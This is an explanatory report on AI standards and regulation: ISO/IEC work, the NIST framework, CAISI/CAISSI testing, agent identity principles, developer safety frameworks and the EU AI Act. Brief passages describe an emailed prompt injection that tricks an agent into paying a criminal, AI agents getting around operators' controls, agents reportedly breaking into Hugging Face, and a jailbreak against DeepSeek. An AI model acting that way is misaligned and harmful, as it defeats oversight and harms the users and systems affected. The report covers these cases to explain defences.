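Interviews by Roberts and Ziosi suggest how bodies such as ISO would cope with questions like these. The interviews covered standards for fairness in language models, meaning that models should not treat groups of people unjustly. The study is not designed to represent every AI problem, but experts have worked on fairness in software for years, so obstacles that persist there may be worse for newer risks. The interviewees praised the bodies' reputation and procedures but also described four obstacles.

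Companies have weak reasons to adopt the standards, and the number of alternatives makes adoption even less likely. Industry groups, engineering consortia and government institutes publish guidance and tests that serve much the same purpose as formal standards. Interviewees said they felt overwhelmed by the choice. A company can also pick the document with the weakest requirements.

Another obstacle is that committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, while fairness also depends on values and national law. Under the US "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if an employer interviews 50% of male applicants, a rate below 40% for women would be a warning sign. One interviewee said that British equality law would not allow companies to use a standard built on this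 rule. Safety involves similar judgements. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model helps a criminal, but they have no special authority to decide what chance the public should accept.

Interviewees also worried about who could afford to take part and how slowly the work moved. Efforts to include more people sometimes slowed it further, because newcomers reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. The technology had also changed. Many methods for reducing bias suit software that sorts people into categories, such as accepting or rejecting job applicants, where a tester can count the outcomes. But a language model writes text for many purposes, and each company that builds on it may use it differently.

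Roberts and Ziosi consider replacing the formal standards bodies, as happened when newer organisations took over internet standards from ISO. They reject the idea because companies needed internet standards to connect their computers, but have less reason to write strict safety rules for themselves. ISO's existing fast-track procedures don't solve the problem either, because they are still slow compared with AI development and their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own text approved.

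They would instead leave settled problems and general procedures to the formal bodies, and have faster groups write detailed technical specifications to accompany the standards. For example, an ISO standard might require developers to test a model for bias, while a benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium, supplied the test. MLCommons already had formal links to the ISO/IEC committee on AI, but the links with government AI safety institutes appeared weak. This division seems sensible for testing methods, but it does not settle who decides what counts as a pass, and that decision could fall to whoever controls the detailed test.

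### Nine doublings in three years

An ISO standard can take three years to write. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated from METR's data that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate it would double nine times in three years, a 512-fold increase. If a model could do two-hour tasks when the committee first met, its successors could do 1,024-hour tasks, or about six months of full-time work, by the time the standard came out.

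The exact rate matters less than it may seem. Over 2019–2025, METR's figures doubled about every seven months. The table compares the two rates.

| Time to write the standard | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

There are good reasons to doubt that either trend describes real work or will continue for three years. METR has said that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, whereas work inside companies is messier. He cites OpenAI data in which the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and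 October than the METR trend would predict.

The same company's data show faster progress at lower rates of success. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so agents completed a larger share of the longer tasks in October than of the shorter ones in March. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain code. These are one company's estimates of its own work, but they make it hard to argue that a test designed in early 2026 would still be adequate in 2029.

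A committee can update its draft along the way, so a new standard doesn't have to describe the models of three years earlier. Each large change may require further discussion and another vote, however. After publication, national bodies still have to adopt the text, and companies have to put it into practice. Private data centres took until 2010, on average, to start using AES, which hadn't changed in the meantime.

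### Requirements that age more slowly

The timing argument is strongest against standards that set a pass mark on a particular test, but much of what standards bodies write is more general. Roberts and Ziosi expect process and management standards to adapt better to new technology. ISO and IEC already have a standard for AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989, and are extending it to advanced models.

| Requirement | What could make it out of date |
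|---|---|
| A model must score below 20% on a named benchmark | developers train on the questions, or someone finds errors in them |
| Testers must use a named harness | a better harness reveals abilities that the old one missed |
| Reports must state the harness, tools, number of attempts and margin of error | a new feature affects the score but has no place in the form |
| Developers must test again after a significant change | people disagree about what is significant |
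| A shared list of terms defines words such as "uplift" | researchers start using the words differently |

The last three requirements could remain usable for several generations of models with small revisions. A common reporting format would also be useful, even before anyone agrees on a pass mark. If every developer had to state the test harness and the number of attempts, readers could tell whether two companies' scores were comparable. Developers would lose little by adopting such a format if their customers came to expect it.

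But a developer could report every detail correctly and still release a dangerous model, because a reporting format sets no limit on risk. A process standard has the same weakness if it requires a company to decide what risk is acceptable but doesn't limit what the company can accept. The Chinese firms that held quality certificates and largely worked as before show that a process standard may change little when customers ask only for the certificate.

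A regulator could supply the missing limit. US agencies can already adopt a private committee's test method while choosing their own level of acceptable risk, and they could do the same with AI. ISO might define the terms and the reporting format, government institutes might update the tests every few months, and a regulator would decide which results should stop a release. The regulator could change the limit without waiting for ISO. However, countries using the same standard might set different limits.

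## What AI standards exist at the end of 2026, and who uses them?

Most AI standards in use at the end of 2026 are general, so they go out of date slowly. They describe how an organisation should manage the risks of AI, and none of the best-known ones sets a score that a frontier model must reach before release. NIST, ISO, IEC and IEEE have all published such standards. Frontier model developers have also written their own safety frameworks.

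### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary guidance, not a FIPS, and NIST wrote it for organisations of any size that build or use AI. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), managing the risks involves four functions:

- govern: adopt policies and decide who is responsible for what;
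- map: work out what the system is for and whom it could affect;
- measure: test for the risks and keep track of them;
- manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and how.

NIST divides these into 72 more specific outcomes. The "measure" function illustrates the work involved. Suppose a hospital wants to use Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, to write up doctors' conversations with patients. Whisper sometimes adds sentences that nobody spoke, and an invented sentence could put the wrong drug in a patient's notes.

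The hospital first has to choose what to measure. It might count wrong words and invented sentences separately, because a note with very few wrong words can still contain a dangerous invention. It then tries Whisper on 1,000 recordings with transcripts that staff have already checked, and finds invented sentences in 10 of them, or 1%. The hospital should also compare groups of patients. If 200 of the recordings are of people with speech difficulties and 8 of the 10 errors are in those recordings, the rate is 4% for those patients and 0.25% for everyone else. After launch, staff might check 50 notes a week against the recordings and ask doctors whether these checks catch the errors they notice themselves.

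The framework leaves the hospital to decide, under "manage", how many invented sentences are too many. The hospital could stop using Whisper for patients with speech difficulties, require doctors to approve every note, or drop the product. Another hospital could follow the same steps, find the same error rates and make the opposite decision, and both could truthfully claim to use the NIST framework. This flexibility makes the framework easy to adopt in any country, but buyers learn little about a product from its supplier's claim to follow the framework.

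The framework has a firmer legal basis than most of NIST's work on AI. Congress directed NIST to develop it in a law enacted in January 2021, according to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The White House can still influence the text, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026, NIST still described the revised version on its website as in progress. The deletions would leave the four functions in place but might affect which harms an organisation thinks to look for.

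NIST is also adapting the framework to particular sectors. In April 2026 it released a plan for a version for operators of critical infrastructure, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST doesn't issue certificates for any version, so nobody can count the framework's users the way ISO counts certified factories.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

NIST's centre for testing AI has had three names since 2023, when the Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had similar responsibilities. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement reported by the trade publication ExecutiveGov,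 though the institute had never had the power to limit anyone. In autumn 2026, when federal agencies switched to the term "super intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre helps NIST write guidelines and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It also makes agreements with developers and tests their models for risks to national security. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says these tests focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Its other tasks include looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems and representing American interests abroad. The centre's view of safety is narrower than that of the Risk Management Framework, which also covers privacy and unfair treatment.

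CAISI can't make a developer hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024. In May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

Developers often supply a version of the model with some or all safeguards removed. If a model refuses every request to write malicious software, testers learn that the safeguards work on those requests, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Few companies would give such a version to an outsider they didn't trust to handle it properly. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with experts from across the government.

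Most of the results stay private. Most of the model evaluations the centre has published since becoming CAISI cover Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without an agreement. In September 2025 NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

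A later report covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model then about six months old, and its skill at cyberattacks closer to that of a four-month-old American model. CAISI compared models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so it solves about 91%.

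These reports help a buyer compare models, but they aren't certificates. CAISI set no passing score for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai did not have to change anything in response to the report.

The centre has also worked with private firms on new tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published 600 chemistry questions from their partnership. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a chemical process that could make either a medicine or a poison. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions that they had themselves identified as having harmful uses.

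### What the June 2026 order changed

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security. The following week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The executive order contains no such instruction.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* does not mention CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, have 60 days under the order to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The three agencies must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director.

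The May draft of the order did not include the Commerce Secretary even among those to be consulted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The final order lets developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in the draft. Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing system.

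The order therefore left CAISI's formal tasks unchanged but gave the NSA the most important decision about cyber risk. Some officials thought the new group would duplicate work CAISI was already doing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead the government's response to AI risks.

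A classified test may be a sensible way to measure an ability that criminals would like to have, but it is a poor candidate for an international default because other governments can't adopt a test they can't see. American manufacturers expected the same problem with SKIPJACK, the secret cipher that the US government promoted in 1993.

According to a report based on unnamed sources, CAISI had to stop publishing while agencies put the order into effect. Senator Ted Budd took the report seriously enough to write to two White House officials on 30 June. In the letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

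If there was such an instruction, it did not stop all publication for long. CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Soon afterwards, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint study of the cyber abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov. In November, NIST published its draft guidance on measuring uplift.

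CAISSI may have stopped evaluating particular models after July. *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a November article on Head Topics, says that the centre had not released its regular assessments since August. Head Topics is a news aggregator that rewrites other outlets' stories, so this is weak evidence, but it fits CAISSI's website, which still featured the July report on GLM-5.2 in late November. The article adds that the centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent director. One director reportedly lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

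Unlike the Risk Management Framework, the centre is not backed by an act of Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, argues for one. A law could stop each new Commerce Secretary from renaming or reorganising the centre, though it would not by itself provide more money or staff.

### Standards for AI agents

CAISI's plans for AI agents resemble the history of Wi-Fi more than its work on dangerous abilities does. It launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 because businesses will make little use of agents that they don't trust or that can't work with their other software. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three areas of work: industry standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity.

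NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and publishes voluntary guidelines, while the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, pays for work on open-source projects (NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026)). NIST does not plan to write the main protocols itself, which follows the usual American policy of leaving standards to private bodies where possible. Industry already had MCP and A2A, so another protocol from the government might only have divided the market.

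The most detailed result so far is a list of ten principles for identifying AI agents and controlling what they can access. NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published it as a blog post in October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) mentions that one threat the principles address is the "confused deputy" attack, in which someone tricks a program into misusing permissions it legitimately holds.

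Suppose an employee lets an agent read her email and pay invoices. A criminal emails her hidden instructions for the agent to pay $9,000 into a new account. If the agent uses her password, the bank sees what looks like an ordinary request from her.

Under NIST's principles, the agent would have its own identity, so the bank could tell who was asking and on whose behalf. It would have permission to pay only known suppliers, and only for a limited time. A separate program with fixed rules would check each payment, so the criminal would gain nothing by persuading the model that the payment was urgent. An unusually large payment would need the employee's approval. The agent's actions would go into a log it couldn't alter, which would help investigators if the other precautions failed.

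Limiting a model's permissions is useful because it doesn't depend on the model behaving well. NIST considers that "guardrails alone are insufficient", and limited permissions reduce the damage whether the model makes a mistake, is tricked or pursues a goal nobody gave it. They do less to prevent harm that needs no special access, such as when a model tells a user how to make a poison.

It is too early to count users. NIST admits that current standards and technology don't satisfy all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations with commercial products before it publishes a full practice guide. But the project's first paper drew more than 600 responses, so interest is high.

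### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

Companies that want an outside body to certify how they manage AI can use ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality.

A company starts by deciding which AI systems and parts of the business the certificate will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff then assess the risks and consider how each system could affect individuals and society. They compare their precautions with a list of 38 controls, covering matters such as data quality, documentation and suppliers, and must justify leaving any out. Once the system is running, the company audits itself, managers review the results, and staff correct any problems.

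The certifier usually visits in two stages. Auditors first check that the documents meet the standard, then interview staff and look through records to see whether people do what the documents say. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

ISO and IEC added two related documents in 2025. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect people, including when to do the assessment and what to record. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certifiers, such as what their auditors must know about AI. Otherwise, a firm experienced in auditing factories could certify an AI developer without understanding how models are trained or tested.

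*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) points out that risk management is only one component of a standard like 42001. Suppose a developer's rules require staff to test every model for dangerous abilities and a vice-president to approve its release. The auditor picks three of the year's ten releases and finds a test report and a signature for each, so the developer passes. It would pass even if one of those reports showed that the model succeeded in 40% of its attempts to break into a company's network and the vice-president signed anyway, or if the other seven models had no test reports.

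The certificate could also remain valid for three years while the developer replaced the model several times. The certificate still has some value, especially for a small, little-known supplier, but a buyer also needs test results for the model it wants to use.

Some large companies have obtained certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 covering four of its AI services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Both companies sell to businesses, many of which already ask suppliers for ISO 27001 certification, so the new certificate fits these customers' existing purchasing procedures. But experts who spoke to Roberts and Ziosi described such adoption as the exception.

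ISO and IEC have been preparing amendments to ISO/IEC 22989, which covers terms, and ISO/IEC 23053, which covers machine learning, to add generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other material. A company that wants more detail on risk can use ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO's general approach to risk management to AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that standards like this one predate general-purpose models, so they are harder to apply to a model that customers can use for almost anything.

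### The IEEE 7000 series

IEEE's AI standards have very little of the network effect of 802.11, its Wi-Fi standard. The series begins with IEEE 7000, published in 2021, which describes how engineers can account for ethical concerns when designing a product. For example, a team making a robot for care homes would ask residents, relatives and nurses what matters to them. If the residents valued privacy, the team might require the robot's camera to switch off in bathrooms, and would later check that the finished product meets this requirement.

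Other standards in the series cover subjects such as bias in algorithms (IEEE 7003) and safe behaviour when something fails (IEEE 7009). IEEE 7001 is easier to test than most because it defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups of people. For users, a robot at level 1 comes with clear information about how it should behave. At level 3, the user can ask the robot why it has just done something and get a brief explanation. The standard leaves manufacturers, customers or regulators to decide which level a product needs.

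The care home robot would work just as well if no other manufacturer used IEEE 7000. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a dissertation comparing AI governance in the EU, the United States, China and IEEE, describes IEEE's documents as practical guidance that isn't tied to one jurisdiction. Companies abroad can therefore use the documents, but that doesn't give them a strong reason to.

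IEEE has removed two of the usual obstacles to adoption. Its 7000 series has been free to read since 2023. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which gave it the same international status as 802.11.

IEEE also runs a certification scheme called CertifAIEd, which has its own sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias. An assessor examines a particular AI product or service, and a certifier decides whether it may carry the IEEE mark. The City of Vienna was an early recipient. Because the assessment is of a specific product or service, it can give customers information that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't. But the criteria deal with ethical design, and a chatbot that is open about its limits and protects its users' data could still help someone plan a cyberattack.

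### The developers' own safety frameworks

AI developers write the documents that deal most directly with such dangers. A typical safety framework names a few severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and describes a level of ability at which a model would become dangerous. If tests suggest a model has reached that level, the company is supposed to add safeguards before going further. For example, it might protect the model's weights more strictly and block requests about dangerous viruses.

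At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing frameworks of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Developers can compare their methods there. The Forum has published a series of technical reports and a guide to what a framework should contain, but it doesn't certify its members.

Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with formal risk management standards, mainly ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which is for AI. They also drew on a medical device standard and an ISO/IEC guide to writing about safety. The table gives some of the main differences.

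| Question | Formal risk standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | top managers, with a separate body overseeing them | depends on the company: an officer, a committee or several executives |
| How does the company find risks? | a broad search for anything that could cause harm | mostly a list fixed in advance |
| When is a risk too high? | when its likelihood and severity exceed the chosen limit | mostly when a model has a certain dangerous ability |
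| How does it study the risk? | several methods, which the company chooses | mostly tests of the model |
| Which safeguards does it use? | general advice | specific measures, such as filters and gradual release |

The frameworks are weakest on how to decide that a risk is too high. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI developers mostly describe a situation they want to avoid, such as a model helping a beginner make a biological weapon, without estimating how likely or how harmful it would be.

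This makes levels hard to compare, even within one company. For example, the "high" level for biological weapons might correspond to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or an average of 10 deaths a year. The "high" level for cyberattacks might correspond to a 1 in 100 chance per year of an attack that kills 10 people, or an average of 0.1 deaths a year. The two risks would have the same label, although the first would cause a hundred times as many deaths on average.

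Developers have a reasonable excuse for not giving such numbers. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights, but nobody has seen enough attacks with frontier models to estimate their frequency. A made-up probability could also give false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues don't insist on numbers, but they want companies to explain how they chose their thresholds, how those thresholds relate to the likelihood and severity of harm, and how they handled uncertainty.

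Another difficulty is that the result of a risk assessment depends heavily on what a company compares its model with. OpenAI's framework explicitly considered "marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, and Microsoft's appeared to do the same. Suppose a company will release a model only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 3 percentage points. If the company compares each model with the previous one, five releases that add 2 points each would all pass, even though together they add 10. If it compares each model with what an attacker could do without AI, the second release would fail.

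A company's criteria for choosing which risks to cover can also leave out a danger. In OpenAI's framework, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its effects had to be either immediate or irreversible. These conditions help staff concentrate on a few serious threats. But requiring risks to be measurable could exclude one that researchers haven't yet learned to measure. ISO 31000, by contrast, tells organisations to consider the limits of their knowledge when they look for risks.

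The frameworks do better on what to do next. Meta linked its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it. Microsoft compared the risk before and after adding safeguards. Some companies run a quick test first and a longer one only if the model shows early signs of a dangerous ability. This saves time, but the formal standards rarely mention it. Several frameworks also provide for outside experts to test models or for staff to report serious incidents. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reports.

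Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine the structure of the ISO documents with the specific measures of the frameworks. They criticise both kinds of document, although their group included people from the Standards Council of Canada and the AI Standards Hub, who might be expected to favour a larger role for standards. The ISO standards they examined are abstract and normally come up for review only every five years.

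The comparison covers only what companies published. A company may keep detailed internal estimates private or ignore parts of its own framework. With ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor at least looks at some of the records. The developers' frameworks differ on when to call for outside experts and how much those experts do, and companies generally decide how much of the evidence to publish.

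## How do laws turn AI standards into obligations, at home and abroad?

A developer can ignore ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, without breaking any law, unless a government has given it legal effect. The European Union gives legal protection to companies that follow standards it has approved. American states have been more cautious. Some make developers explain which standards they use, and some let a company cite good practice in its defence.

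### How a European standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have set broad requirements for product safety and left the technical details to private standards bodies. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls part of a medical device. Articles 9 to 15 cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 17 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to have a quality management system.

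These requirements leave a lot open. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for instance, but the Act gives no figure or test. A standard fills such gaps in five steps:

1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards on particular requirements.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them.
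3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission checks whether the text reflects the Act, a review described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.
5. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

A standard gains its legal effect from being cited. Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system built to a cited standard meets the requirements that standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. An authority can still show that the system breaks the law, but it has to produce the evidence. A provider may ignore the standard, but then it has to prove compliance in some other way.

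The presumption can save money too. Most providers of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, including hiring software, assess their own products. For certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, a provider can do this only if it has fully applied the cited standards. Otherwise it must pay an independent body to assess the system.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate standards, Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. These are meant as a last resort, since the Commission uses private committees largely because it lacks their technical expertise.

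### One standard in force, several in draft

By the end of 2026 the Commission had cited one AI Act standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standard "changes everything", although it gave companies no legal protection at that point.

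Its protection is also narrow. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that providers who apply EN 18286 gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17. For example, if a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the standard, authorities must presume that it has proper procedures for design, testing, documentation and correcting faults. They don't have to presume that the software ranks women fairly, because other articles cover that.

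The standards for those articles are further behind. In May 2026, three CEN-CENELEC drafts went to "enquiry", the stage when national bodies comment and vote: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, and *prEN 18229-1* on logging. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Document | Latest milestone | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | cited in October 2026 | published in July 2026 |
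| Risk management | prEN 18228 | sent to enquiry in May 2026 | not announced with the draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | sent to enquiry on 7 May 2026 | January 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | sent to enquiry on 28 May 2026 | May 2027 |

JTC 21 is also working on accuracy, bias and data set quality, which are among the hardest subjects to write tests for.

### Why the work ran late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. That gave the committee less than two years, whereas an average European standard takes about six, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026), a Romanian report on the Commission's figures. EN 18286 took a little over three years, which was late for the law's timetable but faster than average.

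The committee also started work before legislators settled the final text of the Act in 2024, so experts had to draft against requirements that could still change. They could not simply adopt the international standards either, because ISO/IEC 42001 starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people.

Some questions were not purely technical. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) asked whether the "representativeness" of a data set is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Suppose 4% of a country's workers have a certain disability. A data set in which 4% of workers have it matches the population, but a sample of 1,000 would include only 40 of them, which may be too few to tell whether the software treats them fairly. Including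 200 would make the test better but the sample less like the population, and engineers can't settle that choice by measurement.

The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft began about eight months after its due date, and the enquiry on the logging draft began more than fifteen months late. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to recover some time. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the enquiry on a draft is positive, they can publish it without a final vote and leave any comments for the next version. This could save months, but the published standard might contain a mistake that somebody had already pointed out. If the Commission also missed the mistake, companies would have legal protection for following a rule that experts knew was faulty.

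In October 2026 the European Commission proposed to reform the whole standards system. Prompt Media reports that it wants to bring in other standards organisations in urgent cases, let companies use intermediate results to show compliance before a standard is finished, and cut the average time to develop a standard to four years. Four years would still be a long time for AI, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree to the proposal.

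### The new dates for high-risk systems

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) notes that without a postponement, companies would have had to meet these duties before the technical specifications were settled. Several countries had also been slow to choose their supervisory authorities and the bodies that would assess products.

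EU legislators therefore passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the duties for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts by 12 months to 2 August 2028.

The Commission had first proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. Under that plan, no company would have faced a legal duty without guidance on how to meet it. But company employees sit on the committees that write the standards, and any who disliked the law could have delayed it by working slowly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the final dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards.

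The timetable is still tight. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and the review takes as long, companies will have it at the end of August, three months before the first duties begin. If it is delayed further, companies would have to comply without it, or the Commission would have to write common specifications in a hurry.

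Older products are exempt from the new requirements until their design changes significantly. For example, a company that has sold even one copy of a hiring program before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that design. This gives companies a reason to launch early, but the exemption matters less for AI than it would for lifts, because few AI companies leave a product unchanged for long.

### A code of practice for general-purpose models

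The models behind ChatGPT and Claude come under a different part of the AI Act. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Because the most capable models carry "systemic risk", their providers must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 calculations.

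The European Commission's 2023 request for standards covered high-risk systems, not general-purpose AI models. The EU AI Act lets providers of these models rely on a code of practice until harmonised standards exist. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

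OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs complained that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting the same legal duties.

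The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission doesn't have to start by assuming that the provider complies. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that their effect was limited.

Signatories also have to interpret the Code. Commitment 8 requires them to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee the risk of cyberattacks and the head of a product might own it. A risk team would support and monitor the work, and internal auditors would check the work of all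 three. The report offers a detailed checklist for assigning these responsibilities, based on the wording of the Code, related law and practice in other dangerous industries. It doesn't settle how much risk the people responsible may accept.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

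The Commission has started by sending questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of safety incidents, according to press reports summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In one of these incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

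The same newsletter describes an open letter from three campaign groups that want the Commission to go further if the answers are unsatisfactory. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns for strict AI rules. Even so, relying on self-reporting is a real weakness, because a large fine deters a company only if somebody is likely to notice what it did.

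### American state laws

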